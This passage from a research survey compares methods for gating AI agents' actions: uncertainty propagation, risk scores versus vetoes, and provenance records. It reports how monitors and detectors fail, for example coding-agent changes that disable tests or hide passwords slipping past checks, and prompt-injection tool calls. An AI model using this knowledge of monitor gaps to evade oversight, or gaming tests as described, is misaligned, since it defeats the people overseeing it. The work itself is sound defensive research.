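| May check one random possibility, then acts | 4.8% | 100% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 47.2% | 0 |
| SafeCommit with targeted checks | 2.6% | 100% | 0.55 |

Without checks, SafeCommit was safe mainly because it refused to act in more than half of the episodes. When allowed up to two checks, it acted every time and was about as safe. The simulation made this easy, since each episode had only three to six possibilities and the checks never gave a wrong answer. A real agent may have no check that can settle the question.

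### The number of completions

The number of completions grows quickly, as does the number of combinations of assumptions in de Kleer's system. In one synthetic setting, CAGE had to check 18 sets of labels if one label could be wrong, 109 if two could be, and 256 if three could be.

Many completions differ only in ways that don't affect the decision. Akewar and Ranjan group completions that permit the same actions and keep one from each group. They prove that this never changes which actions the gate allows. The invoice has 20 completions, given ten possible digits and two possible states of the record. These reduce to two groups, one that permits both filing and payment and one that permits only filing. With three candidate actions, there can be at most eight groups, however many facts are unresolved.

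Grouping still takes work because the program has to find out what each possibility permits before it can group them. It can skip this step for facts that clearly don't affect the action. Refusing an action can also be quick, since the program only needs to find one possibility that forbids it, but to allow an action it has to establish that none does.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

The guarantee fails if the truth isn't on the list. Akewar and Ranjan write β for the chance that the system never proposes the true possibility, and derive a limit on the total risk:

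P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β

Better calibration can reduce only the part that comes from α. In their simulation, the share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 2.6 to 10.1 percent when the system left the true possibility off its list about 10 percent of the time. The system still acted in every episode, because the remaining possibilities could all support the same wrong action, and their agreement does not show that the true one is missing.

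CAGE has the same weakness when drift slightly exceeds its declared limit. In a worst-case test with a declared drift of 0.10, an actual drift of 0.11 made 4.6 percent of permissions false in a simulated financial setting and 8.3 percent in a monitoring setting. Roughly 5 percent of stored card scores had drifted by more than 0.10 once they were about ten seconds old. The overall rate of false permissions rose from 1.8 percent with scores up to a minute old to 7.1 percent with scores up to 120 days old.

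Delattre and colleagues recommend setting the limits by deliberately introducing record-keeping errors and measuring their effects. In their tests, a wrong source label or a wrong version of the policy always changed exactly one label, which the declared limits covered. But when a change of format swapped two fields, or a storage error returned another item's record, the numbers usually moved far beyond the limit. Separate validation has to catch those errors before the record reaches the gate.

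A developer could try to complete the list by adding "something else is wrong". For the invoice, that would cover a forgery that neither the new scan nor the fresh lookup could reveal. The gate would then never allow a payment, because no check can rule that entry out and no payment is acceptable if it is true. Someone has to decide when the list is complete enough to leave the entry out.

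## Whether a step's history predicts failure better than its own confidence

Tracking uncertainty from step to step takes extra computation or record-keeping, which is worthwhile only if a step's history reveals risks that its own confidence doesn't. Sceptics can argue that the history would not improve a gate's predictions, because an agent's model usually reads the log of earlier steps before it acts. If an earlier result looks doubtful, the model should already be less confident in its next action, so the gate could rely on the latest confidence figure.

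Supporters of propagation reply that a model can assign high confidence to its next step even when the information that step relies on is wrong. They predict that if two runs have equally confident last steps, the run with more uncertainty in its earlier steps is more likely to fail.

The payment step reports an uncertainty of 0.02 for both the doubtful invoice and one with a clear number and a fresh record, so its own figure can't rank them. The inherited risk is 0.265 for the doubtful invoice and about 0.04 for the clear one. But if the payment step could read the whole log, including the date of the old record, it might report a higher uncertainty for the doubtful invoice. The value of history may therefore depend on how much of the log the last step can read.

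### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to score the same runs with every method, because a method that also changes the agent's answers changes which failures there are to predict. The test also needs a baseline that uses only the last step. Many papers compare a new method with confidence averaged over all steps, but that average already includes history, diluted by routine steps. The score also has to be available before the action, so that a gate can use it to decide whether to allow the action.

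The number of steps taken so far is another useful baseline. Lin and colleagues conducted three experiments with four models, on runs of up to 50 steps, and checked calibration at several points during each run. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A score that grows with every step could therefore look useful only because long runs fail more often. Pooling the results from all these points also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

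### Adding history to the same runs

In the cleanest comparison, Liu and colleagues scored the final outputs of four-agent systems twice, once with the last agent's own score and once with PropUQ-MAS, which adds inherited risk. The agents' own scores came from either the probability of their text or their stated confidence. The tasks were school mathematics, medical exam questions and short programs. Across three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, adding inherited risk raised the AUROC in 52 of 54 comparisons and lowered it in two, both in school mathematics. The average change across all 54 was a rise of 0.056, and the largest rise was from 0.600 to 0.791, for stated confidence on medical questions.

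This supports the case for history, but there may be a simpler explanation. The agents all worked on the same question, so the earlier scores were extra estimates of how hard it was. Combining several noisy estimates can improve a ranking even if no error passes from one agent to another.

One way to test this explanation is to scramble the links between steps. Ma and colleagues did this with RUPA, using the model MiniMax-M2.7 on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants).

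| Version of RUPA | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.718 |
| Half of the links removed | 0.705 |
| No propagation | 0.689 |
| Random links | 0.681 |

Propagation added only 0.029. Replacing the links with random ones removed that whole gain, so it did not come merely from pooling scores. The method kept over half of the gain when half of its links were missing.

Ma and colleagues also grouped MiniMax's GAIA runs by entropy, so that runs in each group had similar ordinary uncertainty scores. In the lowest-entropy group, scores based on token probabilities did no better than guessing, while RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85, as supporters of propagation predict. However, the entropy was measured over the whole run, not its last step, and the result covers one model on one benchmark. RUPA also uses visible problems such as failed tool calls, which can reveal a failing run without any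 uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on tasks in a Linux operating system, where its average AUROC was 0.771, and on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, where it was 0.628. The best alternative, entropy averaged over the steps, scored 0.748 and 0.593. Removing UProp's inherited part lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. That drop overstates the value of history, because for four of the five models UProp without that part did worse than averaged entropy. The full method ranged from 0.003 worse than averaged entropy to 0.054 better.

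TRACER has larger reported gains. Tayebati and colleagues tested it with three models in the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench. Its AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 and was higher than every alternative's in all nine combinations, by 0.040 to 0.201. But TRACER detects loops and mismatched replies as well as uncertain wording, so its success suggests that an agent's behaviour over a run contains information that its confidence does not. This differs from the claim that doubt about one step makes later steps less reliable.

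### Confidence in long conversations with tools

Researchers who were not proposing a new propagation method found weaker results. Oh and colleagues averaged three ordinary uncertainty measures over runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks, and got AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69. Average uncertainty did not reliably separate failed runs from successful ones as they progressed, and in telecom it fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs. They blame the averaging, which gives a question that clears up a doubt the same weight as any other step. Their result is therefore evidence against simple averaging, but a better way of using the history might still work.

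*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) includes a baseline that uses only the last step. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on the three τ²-bench domains and on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a benchmark for tool use. They combined the token probabilities of each turn in several ways, such as taking the average, the lowest value, or only the first or last turn. They also adapted SAUP's weighted formula to their data.

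Across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the best version of SAUP had an average AUROC of 0.434, compared with 0.53 for the probability of the last turn. This is the clearest result against propagation, but the last turn's probability was itself barely better than guessing. The SAUP versions were also adaptations, because the recorded runs lacked some of the information the original method uses.

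Bouchard and Chauhan got better results when, at the agent's final action, they gave the model the transcript so far and asked whether the run had succeeded. The probability the model assigned to "True" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks.

This approach makes the two sides of the dispute harder to separate, because the model gives a single judgement at the current step but bases it on the history. Where it works, a system may not need to calculate inherited risk, as long as the model receives the full record. In the invoice example, the payment step receives only "supplier verified", so it lacks that record.

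Bouchard and Chauhan also tested how stable the next action alone was by holding an airline conversation fixed and having GPT-4o-mini choose its next action several times. Disagreement between these choices predicted failure with an AUROC of at most 0.588. Comparing complete repeat runs predicted failure better, perhaps because small differences in one action can grow later in the run. However, the airline test had only 50 tasks.

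### A relay that hides the first step's evidence

Shi and colleagues report the most consistent advantage for inherited information. They compared LProp with four other methods in eight settings, pairing each of four question sets with each of two small models. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

| Questions | Model | SAUP | TRACER | AUQ | UProp | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
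| BoolQ | Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| StrategyQA | Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| MMLU mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| MMLU mathematics | Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

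LProp's test used a custom-built question-answering relay. For BoolQ, each passage was split into three blocks. The first step read one block, and the next step received the other two in turn, along with whatever the first step passed on. The same model performed both steps and used no tools to act on the outside world.

The comparison also fails the condition that every method should score the same runs. SAUP, TRACER and UProp only estimate uncertainty, so Shi and colleagues added a final step in which the model received the score and reconsidered its answer. Each method then ranked the answers from its own runs. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, LProp's answers were right 83.1 percent of the time and UProp's 78.7 percent, so the two scores were tested on different sets of errors. LProp was also trained on 4,096 BoolQ questions, whereas AUQ needs no training.

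The ablation that compared LProp with bare probabilities and text summaries also included controls to isolate the effect of the inherited content. One control received the first step's probabilities but not its hidden-state numbers, and used a network almost the same size as LProp's. Another received random noise in place of those numbers.

| Questions | Total | Correct, full LProp | Correct, no hidden-state numbers | Correct, random noise |
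|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 840 | 819 | 747 |
| StrategyQA | 480 | 361 | 334 | 279 |
| MMLU mathematics | 314 | 287 | 276 | 258 |
| HotpotQA | 512 | 263 | 247 | 234 |

The inherited numbers therefore helped the second step to answer correctly, and the size of the network doesn't explain the gain. But this ablation measures only how many answers are correct, not how well the system predicts which ones are wrong.

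Shi and colleagues tested that ability in another experiment, in which every method scored the same fixed answers. Their estimator combined hidden states from all the steps of a run. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.81 with Qwen3-8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for the best alternative. On StrategyQA, it was 0.72, compared with 0.69. Unlike the alternatives, the estimator learned from examples labelled right or wrong. They also did not compare it with a version trained on the last step alone. The gain could therefore come from the history, the hidden states or the training.

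### Why the rankings change

UProp, TRACER, RUPA and LProp each had the best average AUROC in the paper that introduced it, but their ranking changes in other papers. In Ma and colleagues' tests, TRACER had a higher average AUROC than UProp for four of six models. In the LProp relay, UProp beat TRACER in six of eight settings.

One reason is that the methods detect different kinds of failure. TRACER detects loops and misunderstandings, which are common in customer service but rare in a relay that releases parts of a passage. UProp should do better when wrong answers come from unstable choices than when the agent repeats the same mistake.

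How well a score predicts failure also depends on the model's success rate. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a score based on a second model's judgment of whether repeated runs reach the same outcome. Its AUROC was 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, where that model succeeded 74 percent of the time. For GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.342. That model succeeded only 11 percent of the time, so most comparisons were between two failures, and agreement did not indicate success.

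The same score can predict failure in one setting and success in another. With GPT-OSS-120B, UProp had an AUROC of 0.716 on τ²-bench but 0.343 on Terminal-Bench 2, where it ranked successful runs as riskier than failed ones more often than not. Bouchard and Chauhan found that 91 of their 240 AUROC results for token probabilities were below 0.5. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, using the first turn's probability instead of the average lowered the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228. A developer could reverse a score that is consistently wrong, but would need data from the same model and task to know when to.

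Some of the changes are probably due to chance. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, a typical 95 percent interval extended 0.10 on either side of the estimate, even when cases with fewer than 20 successes or 20 failures are excluded. Many of the reported differences between methods are smaller than that.

### Early warnings and the step at fault

Most of these scores are calculated after a run has finished, which is too late to stop a payment. TRACER and RUPA are partial exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm in the first fifth of the run for 68 percent of failed airline tasks and 97 percent of failed retail and telecom tasks. But Tayebati and colleagues counted only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often successful runs would have set off the alarm.

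The missing false-alarm rate could be high. TRACER's AUROC for retail with this model was 0.673, and a score with that AUROC must flag at least 31 percent of successes to catch 97.3 percent of failures. The alarm used scores from partial runs, so this limit doesn't apply to it exactly.

Ma and colleagues measured AUROC, which takes successes into account, on partial runs. RUPA ranked these runs better than the alternatives, especially when it had seen only a small or moderate part of each one. The researchers also had agents propose several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest risk score. With Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench 2, this gave a success rate of 21.3 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for random choices and 14.1 percent for choosing by entropy. The history-based score was therefore useful during the run as well as afterwards.

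Predicting that a run will fail is different from finding the step that caused the failure. Ma and colleagues found that the riskiest steps in failed runs were spread throughout the run. But those steps were identified by RUPA's risk score, and a step can score high without causing the failure. To check whether high-scoring steps caused the failures, researchers need benchmarks that label individual steps, and Oh and colleagues found such labels in only 4 of the 44 benchmarks they surveyed.

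When a gate decides whether to hold an action, predicting failure matters more than finding its cause. The prediction has to be about that action rather than the whole run, because an agent could pay the right account and still fail its task by filing the invoice in the wrong folder. Locating the doubtful step matters once the gate has held the payment, because the agent must then choose between a new scan and a new lookup. Lin and colleagues add that estimating whether acting differently now would change the outcome is more useful than forecasting failure.

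### An experiment that would decide the question

None of these tests meets all the conditions for a fair comparison.

| Test | Same runs for every score | Includes a score from the last step alone | Measured before the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropUQ-MAS | Yes | Yes | No |
| UProp | Yes | No | No |
| TRACER | Yes | No | Partly, with alarm rates for failed runs only |
| RUPA | Yes | No clear example | Yes |
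| LProp relay | No | No | No |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Yes | Yes | No |

A decisive experiment would record agents carrying out tasks that end in a consequential action, such as a payment in a sandbox. In a random half of the runs, the researchers would plant a fault in an early result, such as an outdated record. They would also keep natural errors, since planted ones may be unusually easy or hard to detect. Each run would have two versions, with the agent reading the full log at the last step in one and only a summary in the other. The sandbox would carry out every proposed action, even those a gate would have held, so the researchers would know whether each one was right.

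Just before the action, they would calculate five scores for the same run:

- the last step's own confidence
- the number of steps so far
- the last step's confidence combined with inherited risk
- the same combination with the links between steps scrambled
- the model's judgement after reading everything available to the last step

Researchers would fit any weights on separate tasks, then compare the history-based score with the step's own confidence on AUROC and on the rate of false authorization at equal coverage. The sample would have to be large, because narrowing a typical confidence interval from ±0.10 to ±0.025 takes about 16 times as many runs, although comparing the scores on the same runs would reduce that number.

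If inherited risk did not improve failure predictions in either version, the last step's confidence would be enough. If it helped only when the last step read a summary, developers could either carry the risk forward or pass on the full log. If it helped even with the full log, and scrambling the links removed the benefit, the history would contain information about likely failure that the model missed when reading it.

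## Whether one risk score can replace separate conditions

A gate has to turn several measurements of uncertainty into one decision. It can add them into a risk score and refuse the action when the score reaches a threshold, or treat each one as a separate condition and refuse the action if any condition fails. As SecurityWeek explains, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes the same two approaches to controlling access to company resources. The decisions can differ when an action looks good on most measurements and bad on one. For example, a clear account number can make up for an outdated supplier record in a risk score, but with separate conditions the outdated record is enough to block the action.

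### The case for a score

A risk score ranks cases, which helps when people can't review them all. If 200 proposed actions each fail some condition and a reviewer has time for 20, the failures alone don't show which 20 to review.

In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored tool calls by combining the tool's general permissions with the user's request, the sources of earlier results and the history of the run. They tested the score on 450 constructed calls based on prompt injection, a kind of attack they had left out when tuning it. A reviewer who checked the 45 calls with the highest scores would have found 25 high-risk ones, compared with about 16 if the 45 were chosen at random and about 4 if they were chosen using a list of dangerous tools. But on familiar kinds of attack, the score did no better than the list.

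A developer can also adjust a score to suit how much time reviewers have. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their score that ranked calls equally well but had different thresholds. On the prompt-injection calls, the stricter version caught more malicious calls but lowered task completion from 89 to 51 percent.

Scores also allow trade-offs in situations no rule covers. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes such scores for agents that request access for a new kind of task. A language model reads the agent's stated goal, lists the permissions the task needs and estimates its own uncertainty about that list, from 0 to 1. Each tool has a preset risk rating, and the system combines these ratings into one figure for the task by taking either the highest or a weighted sum.

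In one example, an agent wants to isolate a hacked database, which involves changing a firewall (rated 9.5 out of 10) and restoring a backup (7.0). The task's risk is 9.5 and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, so the system sends the request to a person. In another, an agent wants to read sales leads (3.0) and post a count to a chat channel (2.0). The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the request automatically.

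Averaging the ratings would have the same weakness as averaging uncertainties, because adding a harmless step, such as posting a chat message, would make the first task look safer. Fleming and colleagues describe using the highest rating as the simple, conservative choice.

The final rule in Fleming and colleagues' access-control model also keeps risk and uncertainty apart. The model uses a score within a condition, but it sends a request to a person if the risk is above 8.0 or the uncertainty is above 0.6, so high confidence can't offset the danger of a tool. The paper illustrates this with examples but reports no experiment. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) similarly escalates a case if there are too few past examples of it, if the next step is hard to predict, or if too much money is at stake.

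### The case for vetoes

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that some conditions must hold whatever the other measurements show. In this design, each condition returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and the agent may act only if every condition that applies returns "pass":

permit = (g₁ = pass) and (g₂ = pass) and … and (gₙ = pass)

The conditions include whether the action is within the agent's limits, whether its information is fresh and whether a qualified reviewer is available. Each failure leads to a particular response. For example, if an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of a patient's medicines, the freshness condition fails and the agent fetches the list again. The order then needs a clinician's approval. If no clinician is available in time, the agent holds or abandons the order and never submits it without approval.

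Under Zabolotnii's rule, "unknown" has the same effect as "fail". If the supplier database returned a record without a date, the rule would hold the payment until someone found the date. A risk score needs a number for every signal, so it might count the absence of a warning that the record is out of date as zero and treat it as fresh.

This is stricter than checking every completion, which would still allow an action that is acceptable whatever the date turns out to be. A developer can avoid needless holds by declaring that a condition doesn't apply to an action, such as filing, as long as the policy records the reason. Zabolotnii accepts that refusing by default can do harm, for instance by delaying medical care.

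### When a score becomes a set of vetoes

Suppose a gate for invoices has three yes-or-no warnings: an unclear digit (weight 0.5), an old supplier record (0.3) and a missing purchase order (0.2). The risk score is the sum of the weights of the warnings present.

| Warnings present | Score | Refusal at 0.4 | Refusal at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Pay | Pay |
| Missing purchase order | 0.2 | Pay | Hold |
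| Old record | 0.3 | Pay | Hold |
| Unclear digit | 0.5 | Hold | Hold |
| Old record and missing purchase order | 0.5 | Hold | Hold |
| Old record and unclear digit | 0.8 | Hold | Hold |

If the refusal threshold is 0.4, the gate holds the original invoice, which has an unclear digit and an old record. Once a new scan confirms the digit, the score falls to 0.3 and the gate allows the payment, although the record still has a 0.15 chance of being out of date. If the threshold is 0.2, any single warning is enough to hold the payment.

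Zabolotnii proves that this holds generally. Let mᵢ be 1 if warning i is present and 0 if it is not, let wᵢ be its positive weight, and let τ be a positive threshold. The score refuses an action if Σ wᵢmᵢ ≥ τ, and the veto rule refuses it if any mᵢ is 1. If each warning occurs alone in at least one case, the two rules agree on every case exactly when τ is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof has three steps:

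- If no warning is present, the score is 0. This is below τ, so both rules allow the action.
- If τ is no higher than the smallest weight, any single warning brings the score up to τ or above. Both rules then refuse every action with a warning.
- If τ is higher than some weight wⱼ, take the case where only warning j is present. Its score is wⱼ, which is below τ, so the score allows the action and the veto rule refuses it.

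The last step needs a case in which the warning occurs alone. If old records and missing purchase orders always appeared together or with an unclear digit, refusing at a risk score of 0.4 would also lead to the same decisions as the vetoes.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) gives an equivalent condition for scores that award points for passing. Such a score can approve an action that one gate refused exactly when the approval threshold is no higher than the highest score an action can get while failing one gate. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an action that fails only the gate with the lowest weight still scores 0.8, so the threshold must be above 0.8 to block it. Besanson also checked 264 combinations of weights and thresholds for three gates. In the worst combination, the score approved 48 of the 98 sets of responses in which at least one gate would have held the action.

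An earlier draft of Besanson's paper claimed that any score of this kind could override a veto. A reviewer refuted this with an example in which three gates are worth one point each and approval requires 2.5 points. Failing any gate leaves at most 2 points, so the action is never approved. The same example limits a claim in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) that no choice of weights can guarantee a required condition unless the score becomes a system of hard constraints. Lavi's proof assumes that the other signals can always add up to the threshold. When they can't, the score already works as a set of vetoes, which Lavi's exception allows.

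The theorem covers only yes-or-no signals. With graded signals, a limit on the combined risk can stop a dangerous action that passes every separate limit. Suppose the gate holds a payment if the risk from the digit or the risk from the record is above 0.20. The original invoice passes both limits, with risks of 0.10 and 0.15, although the chance of at least one fault is 0.235. A developer who sets separate limits on graded risks therefore also needs a limit on their combination.

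### A test on coding agents

Some published examples set thresholds that no single warning can reach on its own. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory guide, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 percent likely to be asking for login details scores 0.38 if nothing else looks wrong, so it is neither quarantined nor reviewed. Another guide from the same vendor sets a separate limit for each hazard.

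Zabolotnii tested this kind of score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half of the changes were legitimate. Of the 87 faulty ones, 63 should have been blocked, for example because they wrote outside the permitted folders or hid a password in the code. The other 24 needed human review because they moved or disabled tests. The veto rule and the score used the same three yes-or-no detectors.

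| Rule | Admitted, of 63 to block | Admitted, of 24 to review | Legitimate changes refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The example settings used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a refusal threshold of 0.6, so no single detector could stop a change. The score caught only 7 faulty changes, all of them test renames that triggered two detectors. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 matched the vetoes on every case. These were the ones with a threshold no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25, which is consistent with the theorem.

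The zeros in the table make the results look better than they are, because Zabolotnii improved the detectors after a first run and then tested them on the same cases. In the first run, the vetoes and the tuned score each admitted 7 of the 24 changes that needed review.

A second set of 124 cases was a better test of the detectors. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote the cases after seeing only the policy and a public description of the three conditions. Zabolotnii's own tools came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The vetoes and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes. The score with the example settings admitted 78.

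The detectors should have caught 16 of the 35 missed faults, or 26 percent of all 62 faults. These 16 included passwords split across several lines and settings that stopped whole groups of tests from running. Of the other 19, 2 came from a flaw in the test setup, 11 contained placeholder passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and 6 weakened tests in a way that the detectors were never meant to catch.

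The rule for combining signals matters only when a detector has detected a problem, which a badly set score can then hide. Besanson found the same limit with three gates for authority, budget and evidence. Two kinds of plausible but false values passed every gate, so combining the gates didn't help. In the invoice example, a weight or veto for old records has no effect if no component checks their age.

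### Vetoes for limits and scores for routing

Several designs use both fixed rules and scores, but for different purposes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) first removes every option that breaks a fixed rule, then ranks the rest with a weighted score. In its example, a task has to stay in the western United States. The provider with the best fit and the highest predicted confidence is in the east, so the system removes it before calculating any scores. If no provider remains, the system may ask for clarification or ask a person to approve an exception, but it may not quietly turn the rule into a score penalty. Besanson and Zabolotnii also accept scores for choosing among permitted options or routing cases.

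*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that may calculate an overall quality score for a recommendation but accepts the recommendation only if it passes every explicit check. One check requires every number to come from an identified tool result. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scores the risk of the authority an agent holds. It recommends using the score to decide what to review and to spot changes, but not to certify an agent. Two versions of the score had a rank correlation of 0.73, so the order of review depends partly on the formula.

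*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses a learned score only to accept or reject individual pieces of evidence. Fixed rules then decide whether the agent has every required type of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change request. If several rules apply, a refusal overrides a review, and a review overrides a permission. Unknown actions go to review.

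In a test on 60,000 synthetic cases, the system wrongly allowed none. It wrongly allowed 28.7 percent of all cases without the evidence requirements, and it wrongly allowed 21.2 percent without the priority for refusals. However, the correct answers in this test followed the same rules that the system enforces.

In a separate test, two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulations and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, but VeriWeave's fixed rules were more cautious and sent 30 of those to review. The language model Gemma 4 31B, judging each case as a whole, made only four mistakes and never allowed an action that the people would have refused or reviewed. On this set, an overall judgement was therefore as safe as the fixed rules and required fewer reviews. Only 70 of the cases were ones that the people would not have allowed,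 so the test can't rule out that a dangerous action would be allowed in rare cases.

Even when conditions are separate, a score used within one of them can let a strength offset a weakness. VeriWeave's evidence score combines features such as a document's authority, its signature and whether it is current. In principle, a strong signature could make up for a document's age. The supplier record comes from the company's own database and would probably score well on authority, so its age needs a separate limit.

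### Trade-offs that nobody declared

A language model told to apply separate conditions may weigh them against each other instead. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) had models compare two answers on five criteria. They told the models to leave the result undecided whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to use majority voting. Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of these conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer had won on more criteria.

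With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements, so current models can follow such a rule when it is explicit. But when the instructions left out how to trade one criterion against another, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a winner without stating its assumption about that trade-off in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. These models were comparing answers, not authorizing actions, but a gate that relies on a model's overall judgement could also leave its weights unstated.

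Pan and colleagues propose a compromise between a single score and strict vetoes. The people responsible set a range of acceptable weights, and the system decides only if every weighting in that range gives the same result. Suppose a company accepts weights between 0.2 and 0.5 for an old record and sets the refusal threshold at 0.4. The gate would allow the payment under some of these weights and refuse it under others, so it would refer the payment to a person.

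Using declared ranges settles more cases than strict vetoes but adds some risk. On a set of human ratings, the ranges let the system decide an extra 2.5 percent of comparisons. It disagreed with the human rater on 3.9 percent of these extra comparisons, but on only 0.9 percent of comparisons where one answer was at least as good on every criterion.

### Expected loss as a single number

An expected loss also reduces a decision to one number, but strong evidence for one fact doesn't cancel out doubt about another. After a scan confirms the digit, the payment still has an expected loss of $6,000 because of the old record. Unlike a veto on old records, the expected loss also depends on the size of the payment.

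Whether a single number can be used this way depends on its inputs. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a similar calculation. The risks have to be calibrated, the values have to be on a scale where twice the number means twice the harm or benefit, and the total loss has to equal the sum of the separate losses. A weighted sum of warnings usually meets none of these conditions, because a weight of 0.3 for an old record is neither a probability nor an amount of money.

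Even a sound estimate of the loss leaves out what a reviewer could do about it. Park and colleagues therefore rank answers for review with a different formula:

value of review = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

The researchers tested the formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by a version of the formula found 144. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors found by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those found by the formula. The researchers set the values for impact and ease of correction themselves, according to the type of error.

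The richer formula prioritised errors that were easy to correct, and in one detailed run it left unreviewed all 60 answers that misstated the scope of a finding. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, the share it left unreviewed was about 12 percentage points higher than with the ranking by risk.

An expected loss also doesn't show how the possible losses are spread. A 1 percent chance of losing $40,000 and a certain loss of $400 have the same expected loss, but a small company might survive only the second. The figure doesn't show whether a payment is permitted, either. If company rules require a second signature for payments above $5,000, a $40,000 payment needs one even if thorough checks have made its expected loss very small. Adding a penalty for breaking the rule wouldn't solve this, because a large enough late fee could outweigh the penalty and justify paying without the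 signature.

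## Whether the record can be complete, true and current

A risk score or veto can only account for uncertainty that reaches the gate. The history behind an action may be missing a link, contain a false value marked as known, or include an outdated entry. Even an accurate history may not affect what the agent does. Each of these failures has occurred in experiments, and each has at least a partial remedy.

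### Links that the record lacks

A model that writes its own record can leave links out, as happened in some tests of dependency-tethered memory. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared such records with ones written by the runtime, the ordinary program that runs the agents and carries their messages. Each agent in a chain had to report which message its data came from, whether it had seen the original source, and how many steps had already transformed the data. A record was complete only if every agent got all three right. In the development cases, the models' records were complete in 69 percent of runs and the runtime's in all of them. The runtime's records were also complete in all 480 runs of a later test.

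Clear instructions can close much of this gap. In a separate set of 840 runs, the models' records were complete in 202 when the form gave only the type of each field, and in 834 when it explained what a correct value would be. But even with explanations, at least one agent misreported a permission in 676 runs, getting wrong either what an outside message had claimed was allowed or how far to trust that claim. A chain of agents can therefore preserve where information came from and still misreport what anyone may do with it.

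The runtime logged each message's identity, the data it concerned, its parent message, the policy version, whether the agent had seen the raw source, and the number of transformations. It didn't need the model to report any of these, because the runtime delivers every input and executes every call.

A log of the inputs to each step can't show which ones the model relied on. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes models that call an image tool and then answer without using what the image shows. A log of such a run would show a dependency on the image that didn't exist. For the invoice, the log would show that the summarising step received both the scan and the supplier record, but not whether "supplier verified" was based on either.

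A cautious developer can count every input as a dependency, as conservative source labels do, but the record will still omit anything the model supplies from its training. If the model treats an invoice without a currency sign as being in dollars, no input in the log is the source of that assumption.

Links can fail even when all the data arrives. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, 15 agents each held part of a protected record and passed that part to a coordinator. Every part arrived in all 168 runs, but in 19 of them the gate couldn't connect the parts to a single record. It then allowed a forbidden action, because its rule applied only to records it could identify. Refusing every action with an untraceable source would have stopped all 19 forbidden actions, but would also have blocked the legitimate uses of those records.

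### Finding the responsible step afterwards

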